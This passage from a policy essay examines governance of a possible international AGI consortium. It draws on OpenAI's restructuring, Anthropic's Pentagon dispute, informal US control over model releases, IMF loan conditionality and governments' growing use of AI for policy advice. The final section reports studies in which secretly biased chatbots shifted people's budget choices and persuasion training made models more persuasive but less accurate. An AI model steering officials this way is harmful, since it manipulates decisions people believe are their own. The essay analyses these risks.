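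A consortium's council would have a similar power over its director and the same difficulty using it. A monopoly would change the bargaining because engineers who left would have no rival laboratory to join, although the council would also have no other engineers to hire.

### What two attorneys general saved

By 2024 OpenAI wanted to end the charity's control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, were the officials best placed to object, because state law makes them guardians of charitable assets. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the original plan would have ended the charity's oversight of the profit-making business. After more than a year of review, both attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to oppose a revised plan. The California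 Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that the charity keeps control of the new company.

OpenAI's for-profit company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. The non-profit owns about a quarter of the company and appoints its directors, and the company no longer caps investors' returns. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the non-profit's safety committee can stop the release of a product, and that the non-profit had a year to ensure that at least two of its board members did not also sit on the company's board. This is a weak requirement, because all the other directors could still sit on both boards and so supervise themselves.

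Critics of OpenAI's restructuring disagree about how much the concessions matter. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, counted 20 of them. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) still describes the outcome as contrary to the charitable mission, but much better than the first plan, mainly because directors must put the mission before shareholders in safety and security decisions. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told the Inquirer that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The board did try once, in November 2023, when it fired chief executive Sam Altman, but he was reinstated within days, which supports Weissman's view.

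The attorneys general succeeded partly because OpenAI needed their consent to restructure, and half of a planned $40 billion investment by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on the restructuring. The attorneys general could withhold that consent without having to prove in court that OpenAI had broken a promise.

OpenAI rewrote its principles again in April 2026, this time without consulting others. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* notes that the new text omits the fiduciary duty to humanity, replaces many of the company's commitments with recommendations to governments and others, and allows for future trade-offs between its principles. The article treats the pledge to help a rival as a holdover from the years when OpenAI had no serious rivals.

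| OpenAI's commitment | What became of it | Who enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| Share plans and capabilities openly | Gone from its filings since 2018 | Nobody |
| Freedom from the need for financial return | Capped profits from 2019, uncapped from 2025 | Nobody |
| Non-profit control | Survived, in a weaker form | Two attorneys general |
| Duty to humanity first | Absent from the 2026 principles, but the mission still comes before shareholders on safety and security | Two attorneys general |
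| Stop competing and help a safer rival | Never used | Nobody |
| No military use | Dropped in January 2024 | Nobody |

Outside officials with their own legal powers backed the OpenAI commitments that survived. OpenAI kept or dropped the others as it saw fit.

### A web page and a contract

The military ban was the easiest to remove. Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses. The next version still prohibited using its models to develop weapons or harm people, but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI could make this change by editing its website, whereas ESA's members had to agree among themselves before they could read "peaceful purposes" to include defence. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with the arms maker Anduril on defence against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

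Anthropic also took military work, but wrote limits on use into its contracts. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is the best record of what followed. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026, the usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model.

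In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but not the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do for surveillance.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept. If he refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress had intended for saboteurs. Or it might declare Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that these threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

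Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. It described a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater", though as the head of a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

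### Who may veto an army

Hegseth complained that "unelected tech executives" wanted a veto over military operations. Nobody had elected Amodei, and it is reasonable to want armies to answer to governments, not their suppliers. Lin answered that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else, but not to punish Anthropic for criticising it.

According to a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two limits. Michael later described this as demanding an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond its usage policy, and the offer was presumably meant as a concession. Michael's description is nonetheless close to what the offer would have meant in practice, because a developer that grants exceptions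 case by case helps decide which operations go ahead, while one with a flat ban only declines to sell something. This matters more for a consortium than it did in court, because a developer can take on that role by trying to be helpful.

### In court and in practice

On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process. But the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic had to challenge that designation separately in the federal appeals court in Washington.

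Anthropic has so far lost in the D.C. Circuit. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that in April the judges refused to suspend the designation, because they gave more weight to the military's need to choose its own AI during an active conflict than to a contained financial risk to one company. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.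 The case was still open in late November.

After a court ruled in Anthropic's favour, Michael said the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Yet Lin cites news reports that in April, weeks after the ban, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. Anthropic kept its two limits but lost much of its defence business. It told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But it had other customers, and in November it raised its record sum on the stock market.

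The limits themselves had less effect, because they determined only what Anthropic would agree to. The Pentagon had several other suppliers, and since January Hegseth had required the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

### Nineteen days without the best models

In June 2026 an executive order invited developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and specified that this was not a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of American technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6.

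An October article on the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the government now licenses models in practice. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, goes further and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, in what he likens to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the government has gained power over frontier AI the way international organisations gain theirs, by stretching an old rule and making requests that nobody refuses. VandeHei approves of the result, which did at least mean that someone outside the company that made a model could take it off the market.

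### The NSA's request

The same agency is involved in the latest case. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers were unaffected. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. They were withholding their methods and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

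The companies announced no pause in the research and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries. But a Reuters report published two days later, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), cites two unnamed people who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already paused at the NSA's request. One of them said that Anthropic had been waiting since October. VandeHei confirms the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The joint statement does not deny a pause, so the accounts are compatible, and the companies have probably done more than they announced.

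According to Reuters, the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and give the agency a first look at important findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. The companies seem to have stopped such work anyway. One source put the delay at Anthropic at nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions. The security expert Christopher Soghoian says "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the same research.

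A consortium would find this request much harder to answer. An undisclosed weakness in encryption is most useful to an intelligence agency when few others know of it. MacAskill's draft treaty has nine founders, and most have an agency that would want to know first. If the consortium told all of them, the secret would probably not last. If it told one, it would help that member spy on the rest. If it told nobody, its own staff could read the messages of every founding government.

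### What changes with several governments

Washington's power over the two companies came from contracts, a procurement blacklist, export controls, informal requests and the threat of compulsory supply, rather than from a single law. Anthropic gave way on most of its usage limits and on the June withdrawal, and apparently on cryptography. It held out on two limits because it could sue and had enough revenue from other customers.

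No single member should be able to put that much pressure on a consortium. Under MacAskill's draft, if all shares carry votes, the United States would have to persuade some allies before it could change the constraints on the model specification or repeat what happened in February 2026. This is an advantage over a national project. But if enough members agreed, the consortium's managers would have less protection than Anthropic did. The First Amendment would not shield an international organisation from the governments that own it, and those governments would also be its main customers.

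Members would also have more reason to press for exceptions. The Pentagon lost one supplier when Anthropic refused, but a monopolist's refusal would keep frontier AI out of every member's autonomous weapons. Hegseth's objection to an unelected veto was weak because he could replace Anthropic, and it would be much stronger against a body with no competitors. Defence ministries would insist on a say in every exception.

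The consortium's independence from national control depends on where its people and machines are. Under the draft treaty, a private company would build the AI, and the obvious candidates are American. Half of the computing power could also be in the United States. Washington could then use much the same tools it has used on Anthropic to compel the contractor and control its engineers without asking the other members, who would have only their votes on a council.

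If the founders spread the staff and data centres so widely that no state could compel the consortium, they would also remove the outside control that worked on the companies. No attorney general would have to approve a change in its structure, and no commerce department could make it withdraw a model in a day. International organisations usually have immunity from lawsuits, as Intelsat did, so people harmed by the consortium might be unable to sue it. The members could replace some of this control by making it easier to stop the consortium than to loosen its limits. For example, a small group of members might be able to suspend a model, while lifting a ban on surveillance would take nearly all of them. The draft treaty has no such quick way to withdraw a model.

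## The International Monetary Fund and the power to allocate

Just as Washington pressured Anthropic by refusing to buy from it, a monopoly consortium could pressure governments by refusing to supply them. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has had that kind of power for decades, because it lends to governments when few others will. It first asked borrowers to balance their accounts, and later also asked for changes to their labour laws, courts and state-owned companies.

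### A lender that lost its first job

Governments founded the Fund at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in 1944 to support a system of fixed exchange rates. Each member promised to hold its currency close to a set value against the dollar. A country that paid more abroad than it earned could run out of the foreign currency it needed to keep this promise, so the Fund would temporarily lend it some. Without the loan, the country might have blocked imports or devalued its currency at its neighbours' expense, as many governments had done in the 1930s.

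The United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971, and by 1973 the main currencies were floating. George Shultz, the US Treasury secretary at the time, later accused the Fund of having "turned to new areas" once its original role had ended. Goldstein, Geithner and colleagues (2003), in *IMF Structural Programs*, quote him but read the Fund's charter differently. The charter commits the Fund to "exchange stability", which they interpret as broader than fixed rates, and has always allowed loans to members with payment problems. On that reading, the lending was within the Fund's mandate, and the mission creep was in the conditions attached to the loans.

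At first, the IMF asked borrowing governments for little beyond a smaller deficit, tighter money and a cheaper currency. Governments decided which taxes to raise or what spending to cut. That changed in the 1980s, when many developing countries could not pay their foreign debts and the United States pushed for loans that would also make their economies more market-based.

The Fund's 1979 guidelines could have prevented this. They confined the conditions that control payment to broad economic measures, such as government borrowing, and allowed others "only in exceptional cases" where their effect on the whole economy made them essential. But almost any policy affects the whole economy somehow. In 1986 and 1987 the Fund also created new loans for poor countries, meant to bring about wide-ranging reform, and Goldstein and colleagues found little guidance on what those loans could not cover.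 In July 1997 its board accepted involvement in a country's governance, including corruption, if the "current or potential" economic effect was significant, though the purposes listed in the Fund's charter had never changed.

### Korea, 1997

Five months later South Korea was running out of foreign currency. Its banks had borrowed abroad for short periods, and foreign lenders were refusing to renew the loans. On 4 December the IMF (1997) approved a credit of about $21 billion over three years. Korea could draw $5.56 billion at once, another $3.58 billion on 18 December after a first review, and about $2 billion on 8 January after a second. Later instalments depended on Korea meeting targets.

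The Fund can attach conditions to such a loan in several ways. The borrower must complete a prior action before the board will consider the loan or its next review. Missing a performance criterion stopped the payments automatically unless the board granted a waiver, while missing a benchmark led only to a discussion. Korea's programme covered its banks, which were central to the crisis, but also trade, corporate governance and the labour market.

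The first programme failed to stop the run. On 24 December the IMF (1997) announced that Korea would speed up its reforms, after consulting representatives of the president-elect, Kim Dae-jung. Kim had won the election six days earlier and would not take office until February, so the Fund was in effect negotiating with two governments. On 6 February 1998 Korean unions, employers and the state reached an accord on labour-market flexibility, which the Korean government reported to the Fund as a "milestone" that would help attract foreign capital.

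The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office later judged, in *The IMF and Recent Capital Account Crises*, that the agenda had been "broader than seemed necessary". It traced the turning point instead to 24 December, when the big international banks agreed to renew their loans. Korea's economy shrank by 6.7% in 1998 and recovered strongly in 1999. It had stabilised well before it could carry out most of the reforms, and reform outside finance slowed once growth returned. The evaluators added that the reforms may still have done long-term good.

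Goldstein and colleagues set out the opposing argument. Seven of Korea's thirty largest conglomerates were essentially bankrupt before the crisis, and lenders might not have trusted a government that left such problems alone. Korean reformers had also wanted many of these changes for years but could not get them past powerful opponents. These points make the Fund's role look less intrusive, but a foreign lender's money still settled a dispute among Koreans.

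### Counting the conditions

In *IMF conditionality and development policy space, 1985–2014*, Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King (2016) collected 55,465 conditions from loans to 131 countries. They count a condition each time it applies in a year, so a borrowing limit that the Fund checks every quarter counts four times. Ukraine had 148 conditions in 1999, the most of any country in a single year. Korea's loan documents from 1997 to 1999 were still secret when they collected the data.

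When Horst Köhler became head of the Fund in May 2000, it faced strong criticism over the conditions it had attached to loans in Asia. Critics often cited its demand that Indonesia break up a clove and plywood monopoly, the example used in *Refocusing IMF Conditionality*. Köhler soon began a reform, and under new guidelines in 2002, staff were to set only a few, critical conditions.

The Fund's evaluation office checked the results in 2007 and again in *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (Kincaid 2018). Both studies cover structural conditions, which require a specific reform, such as a privatisation, instead of a numerical target. Eurodad, a European network of campaign groups, made its own counts in *Conditionally yours* and in later research, which the Bretton Woods Project reports in *Structural adjustment is dead long live structural adjustment* (2019).

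| Count by | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kentikelenis and colleagues | All conditions applying in a year, median programme | 23 in 1985, 47 in 2004, 33 in 2008, 44 in 2014 |
| Kincaid | Structural conditions per programme per year | 17 in 1997–2000, 17 in 2001–04 |
| Kincaid | Structural conditions per completed review | 9.3 in 2003–07, 6.2 in 2010–17 |
| Eurodad | Structural conditions per loan | 14 in 2003–04, 13.7 in 2005–07, 19.5 in 2011–13, 26.8 in 2016–17 |

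The guidelines do not seem to have reduced the number of conditions at first. The number per review later fell by a third, but partly because the Fund was completing more reviews each year. Kincaid found no change in the number of conditions per programme per year between 2003–07 and 2010–17. Eurodad reports a steep rise, but it is a campaigning organisation and uses a different method from the Fund's. The Fund's 2018 review also found that the number had risen.

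More conditions do not always give the Fund more control. The 2007 evaluation examined 1,306 structural conditions and found that fewer than 5% would bring lasting change. Many required little more than preparing or announcing a plan, and governments met only about half of all the conditions on time. The Fund had also moved back towards its core subjects of budgets, central banks and exchange rates. The 2002 guidelines may have narrowed the range of conditions more than they reduced the number.

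In May 2026 a former IMF adviser wrote in Dawn's *The lender that governs* (2026) that Pakistan's current loan had reached 75 structural conditions and 30 standing commitments, in areas from energy to anti-corruption. These build up over a 37-month programme, so the total is not comparable with the yearly counts. The IMF (2026) is reviewing 132 of its programmes, and its board is then due to reaffirm or revise the guidelines.

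### Would anyone repay without conditions?

The Fund defends its loan conditions by arguing that borrowers would not repay without them. Its charter requires "adequate safeguards" for money that belongs to all its members. The Fund has no equivalent of a bank's right to take a borrower's house, so the nearest thing it has to collateral is the country's promise to fix whatever caused the crisis.

The loans are also cheap. The Fund charged a little over 4% in the late 1990s, when private investors were asking many developing countries for 3.75 to 17 percentage points more than the US government paid. At that rate, the Fund would need some way to limit demand even if every borrower were honest. Governments still tend to wait until they are in serious trouble before asking for a loan, so they must find the conditions hard to accept.

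This is a good reason to ask for a smaller deficit, but a weaker one for most of what the Fund asked of Korea, which finished repaying in August 2001, about three years early, with much of the reform agenda incomplete. Goldstein and colleagues also report a more troubling argument for detailed conditions. A government told to cut its deficit might cut hospitals or a prestige car project, and the choice matters a great deal. Having demanded the cut, the Fund was partly responsible for the result, as critics pointed out. From the late 1990s it added minimum levels of social spending to its loan conditions, so criticism of its narrow focus also helped to widen its role. Kentikelenis and colleagues found results for 362 of these spending targets in sub-Saharan Africa, of which governments met 184.

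Others also used the Fund's loans for their own purposes. The 2007 evaluation found that aid donors, the World Bank and the EU relied on the Fund's conditions to monitor their own programmes, and that some governments asked for conditions to help them win arguments at home. The Fund's largest members urged the anti-corruption measures in Indonesia. An AI consortium should expect the same. A member that cared about copyright, drug policy or labour standards would see that access to the best AI was the easiest way to make other countries care about them too.

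Borrowers had some choice of lender, which a monopoly consortium's customers would lack. In 1998 Malaysia was among the first to take Japanese money on easier terms than the IMF's.

### What a monopoly developer would have to hand out

The Fund allocates only foreign currency, mostly to countries in trouble. A monopoly on AGI would involve at least five kinds of allocation, which would affect every country all the time.

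| To allocate | Questions the consortium would face | Rule in MacAskill's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Profits | How much to reinvest, and who gets the rest | Shares by investment, with 10% for countries in good standing |
| Computing power | Who may buy advanced chips or use the consortium's own | Members may buy frontier chips |
| Access to models | Which models to open, to whom and at what price | Countries in good standing may buy access to whatever the organisation opens |
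| Early access to discoveries | Who learns first about a new drug, material or software flaw | The organisation owns its work and can pass the rights to companies |
| Permission to trade | Who may buy and sell AI products | Anyone in good standing |

Computing power might be the most important of these. Sending a country a million chips that run AGI would be like sending it migrant workers who need only electricity. The consortium would also have to decide how much AI labour to sell in total. Selling more would lower prices and perhaps wages everywhere, while selling less would keep both higher but delay better medicine for poor countries. Central banks make similar choices about money, but those mostly affect one economy.

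### Neutral rules are still policies

Even a simple rule for distributing the consortium's computing power would be a political choice, because each rule favors different recipients. Suppose the consortium had a fixed amount to distribute each year. With equal shares for every country, Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, would get as much as India, which has more than 1.4 billion, and a country that split in two would double its allotment. With shares by population, India and China would get over a third between them. Selling to the highest bidder might put the computing power to its most profitable use, but most of it would go to rich countries and large companies.

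Each rule rests on a respectable principle: that states are equal, that people are equal, or that things should go to whoever will pay most. Choosing a rule decides which countries grow fastest, so the choice is an economic policy for the world, even if nobody at the consortium ever makes an exception to the rule.

The Fund tried something like this in August 2021, when it created $650 billion of special drawing rights, a reserve asset that members can exchange for hard currency, and gave them to all its members without conditions. Each member's share was proportional to its quota in the Fund, which roughly reflects the size of its economy. Low-income countries got about $21 billion, or 3%, in the middle of a pandemic. The quota rule sent most of the money to the countries that needed it least, even though nobody had discriminated against the poorer ones.

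### A trillion dollars under the draft treaty

The draft treaty from Forethought combines two of these rules. It reserves 10% of equity for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among the countries and half allocated by population. Suppose the organisation makes $1 trillion a year and pays all of it out, and 190 countries with a combined 8 billion people are in good standing. Those countries would share $100 billion a year. Each would receive about $263 million from the equal division, plus $6.25 for each of its people.

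| Population | Equal share | Population share | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $263 million | $0.06 million | $263 million | about $26,300 |
| 20 million | $263 million | $125 million | $388 million | $19.41 |
| 1.4 billion | $263 million | $8.75 billion | $9.01 billion | $6.44 |

The $388 million would be a very large sum for a tiny island state, but it would add only about 0.4% to the national income of a country with 20 million people and an income of $5,000 a head. The United States would get $520 billion, though it would also have paid for 52% of the investment.

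If the country of 20 million lost good standing, it would lose far more than its dividend. Suppose it imports $30 billion of goods and services a year and a fifth of that counts as AI-related. It would lose $6 billion of imports, more than 15 times the dividend, and whatever it exports in the same category. It could no longer buy access to the models that firms in neighbouring countries use, and it would lose the organisation's promise not to use AI against its sovereignty. It would also lose its claim to "a fair share of newly-valuable resources", which the draft promises to countries in good standing but does not define. These might include minerals or orbits that AGI made valuable.

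A government that turns down the Fund loses a loan, and often other loans that depend on the Fund's approval, but it can still trade. The organisation in the draft would therefore have more leverage than the Fund, with much less text limiting how it used that leverage. The draft's limit on training runs is fairly precise, but its rule against "other aggressive action" is vague. The phrase might widen, much as the Fund's "exceptional cases" did, from sheltering hackers to smuggling chips or refusing an inspection, until it covered most of what members disliked.

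The money could also give the other recipients a small, perverse incentive to be strict. The draft does not specify what happens to an excluded country's share. If the remaining countries divided it, excluding one with 1.4 billion people would raise the payment to the country of 20 million from $388 million to about $416 million, which is probably too little to change many votes.

### Can a formula replace judgement?

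Other proposals from 2025 and 2026 divide the gains differently. Bostrom's share-ownership model would distribute them through the market, so people without savings would get little directly. In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries build AI skills and computing power. At the assumed level of profit, the draft treaty's 10% would bring in more than 30 times that amount every year. Recipients would also be entitled to the money, whereas a fund has to choose which projects to support.

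An automatic dividend would remove some discretion, since anyone can check a division by 190. But the organisation would still decide what counted as profit. It could reinvest everything in the next training run, which would reduce the 10% to nothing that year, or license its discoveries cheaply to a company that then profited from them. A share of revenue would be harder to manipulate.

A formula also lasts only as long as the people who can change it want to keep it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, and state law sets a formula for the amount. In 2016 the governor, facing a budget shortfall, vetoed about half of that year's dividend. The state's supreme court upheld the veto, and legislators have since negotiated the amount each year as part of the budget.

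The Fund's members chose judgement over rules twice. When its evaluators suggested capping the number of structural conditions, most of the board thought this "overly rigid and mechanistic", as Kincaid recounts. In 2009 the Fund dropped the structural conditions that stopped payments automatically. Staff now judge whether a programme is on track overall and recommend to the board whether to pay. Borrowers welcomed the change because small delays had meant asking for a waiver, but it gave staff more discretion. The Fund also created a credit line with no conditions after approval, for countries whose policies it already considers strong. It makes that judgement when a country applies, which is roughly how good standing works.

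A reasonable compromise for an AI consortium would be to handle these decisions separately. The dividend could go to every country regardless of its standing, so that nobody could threaten to withhold it, and an outside court could rule on who had broken the training limit. The consortium would still have to judge whether a particular customer was too dangerous to receive models, chips or discoveries, and no formula can do that reliably. Forethought's proposal to require a leading project to sell the weights of somewhat weaker models would help more, because a country that already had a model nearly as good would lose much less if the consortium refused it the best one.

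## Governments that take policy advice from AI systems

An AI consortium with the only frontier model would advise most of the world's governments at once. It could shape their policies without giving them orders or withholding money, as the IMF does with its loans, because governments that trust and rely on its advice would carry it out themselves. Several governments already use commercial AI systems to draft laws and assess policies, so the early stages of this reliance are visible.

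### Japan, the Emirates, the United States and Sweden

Japan has described its arrangements in the most detail. Since May 2026 about 180,000 officials across all its ministries have been able to use Gennai, a generative AI platform that the government's Digital Agency runs. The agency explains the terms in a briefing for local authorities, *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026). In March staff could choose from one Amazon model and two of Anthropic's Claude models. The contracts forbid suppliers to train on what officials type, and all processing takes place in Japan. The agency's principles require officials to take part in the work and not simply accept the output.

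That same May the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, told the upper house that Gennai had drafted the answer he was giving, Digital Today reported. In late October the agency began a trial of an app built to draft such answers. An official enters a lawmaker's question and within minutes gets several drafts based on past government answers, according to Jiji Press's *AI App Aids Japan Govt Workers to Draft Parliamentary Answers* (2026). A "political judgment" mode adjusts the draft to reflect political considerations. The agency says that officials finalise each answer and that it will not delegate judgement to AI (News On Japan's *Japan Introduces AI to Reduce Civil Servants' Workloads*). That may well be true, but officials who choose between drafts have a narrower role than those who write their own.

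The United Arab Emirates has given AI a more formal role. In June 2025 its prime minister announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, The National (2025) reported. In September 2026 the cabinet launched 32 "AI advisors" that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each proposal and make recommendations. It also approved a system for issuing cabinet decisions, supported by the same technology. The advisors work from an approved set of sources. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, which announced the launch, does not name the model, its supplier or whoever approves the sources, so outsiders cannot tell whose judgements the recommendations reflect.

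In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft safety regulations with Google's Gemini, and had already used it to draft an aviation rule. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing, and one employee took this to mean that staff would mostly proofread. The department's general counsel said he wanted rules that were "good enough". Google had offered Gemini to federal agencies for less than 50 cents per agency for an introductory period. Courts are the main outside check, because federal agencies have to show reasoned decision-making. Former officials warn that courts may overturn AI-assisted rules (SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026)).

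Many members of Sweden's parliament have used AI to help write motions, although parliament never decided to adopt it. Researchers trained a detector on 1,400 Swedish motions from before chatbots existed and on AI-written versions of them. They found AI-assisted passages in 9.4% of motions in the 2025–26 session, up from 1.7% three years earlier. None of the motions disclosed the use of AI, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*. Nobody negotiated terms of supply or set any checks on this use.

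### From useful advice to dependence

Mission creep starts when AI systems give governments better advice than they could otherwise get. A small country's finance ministry might have a dozen economists, and a frontier model can give it a competent analysis of any tax within an hour. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) argues that governments should use such tools, and for a ministry like this one the argument is hard to dispute.

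Then expertise in the ministry shrinks. The US Department of Transportation had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 lawyers, in the year before it planned to use Gemini. AI makes empty posts easier to tolerate, although it did not cause those cuts. Japan gives a shortage of future civil servants as one reason for building Gennai. The people who remain may also get worse at the work. In a study at four Polish centres, endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI. A few months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study was observational, and finding growths is quite different from writing a budget, but it is some of the best evidence available on lost skill.

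The Digital Agency wants its officials to preserve their knowledge by writing down their procedures and criteria as "skills" that AI agents can run and other ministries can reuse. This should help when somebody retires. It also stores the knowledge in a form that is most useful to people who have the AI.

Officials then lose the ability or the time to check the advice. The British defence ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI output and does not track its use centrally (Thomas 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas was talking about IT tasks and wanted tight limits on what AI agents could touch, but an understaffed policy department has the same problem.

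Ministers have to justify rejecting an AI system's advice, but not accepting it. If a policy fails, a minister who followed the best model in the world can say that anyone would have done the same, an excuse that isn't available to one who overruled it.

Governments mostly do not take policy advice from AI systems yet, and for now being seen to use AI tends to embarrass them. In November, Downing Street played down photographs of an aide using ChatGPT on one of Prime Minister Burnham's speeches and insisted that he writes most of them himself (New Vision's *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work* (2026)). Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, drew criticism for using chatbots as a "sounding board" (Euronews (2025)). Irish government departments say their staff may not use AI to generate answers for parliament (Hosford (2026), in *Government departments deny using AI to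 answer questions from TDs*).

Government attitudes toward using AI could change quickly. Britain's AI minister has already ordered changes to guidance that urged civil servants to limit their use of AI (Koopman (2026), in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*).

When governments take policy advice from an AI model, value judgements in the model's specification shape policy. Advice on pension reform, for example, will reflect some trade-off between today's pensioners and tomorrow's taxpayers, even if nobody at the developer thought about pensions. With many developers, these leanings differ and partly cancel out, whereas under a monopoly one governing board would approve the specification for every government's adviser.

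### Do people follow bad advice?

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which consultants at the Boston Consulting Group worked on a business problem chosen so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of those working without AI found the right answer, compared with about 70% of those who had GPT-4 and about 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short training in using it.

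Longer training doesn't seem to be enough either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI course used advice from ChatGPT to diagnose six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73%, while the others scored 85%.

AI can also influence people's political judgements. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues had about 300 American Democrats and Republicans play a mayor dividing money between schools, welfare, public safety and veterans. Each consulted a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to lean left, lean right or stay neutral. Participants shifted their budgets towards the chatbot's leaning, even when it conflicted with their own party's. Those who knew more about AI were somewhat less affected.

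Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an AI that suggested how to finish their sentences, always favouring one side. Participants' views drifted towards that side, and most of them did not notice the bias. Telling them about it, before or afterwards, did not reduce the drift.

The developer has considerable control over the strength of this influence. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy. A consortium would presumably not train its model to persuade ministers, but its customers would find it hard to tell if it had done so.

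Some results are more reassuring. In three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that people were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which the tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. The scandal may have made them wary, which would mean that officials can learn. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to slow down, for example by making their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, but participants liked these designs least.

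Most of these experiments were short, and they usually tested people with no responsibility for the outcome, using models much weaker than today's. A better model gives wrong advice less often, but its mistakes are harder to spot. The experiments make it plausible that officials would defer too much, but we can only guess how much a ministry would defer after five years of good advice.

### Forty ministries, one adviser

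Suppose interest rates rise and forty governments can't repay their foreign debts in full. Each owes $10 billion and has to restructure, which means persuading its creditors to accept less money or wait longer for it. All forty finance ministries ask the consortium's model what to offer.

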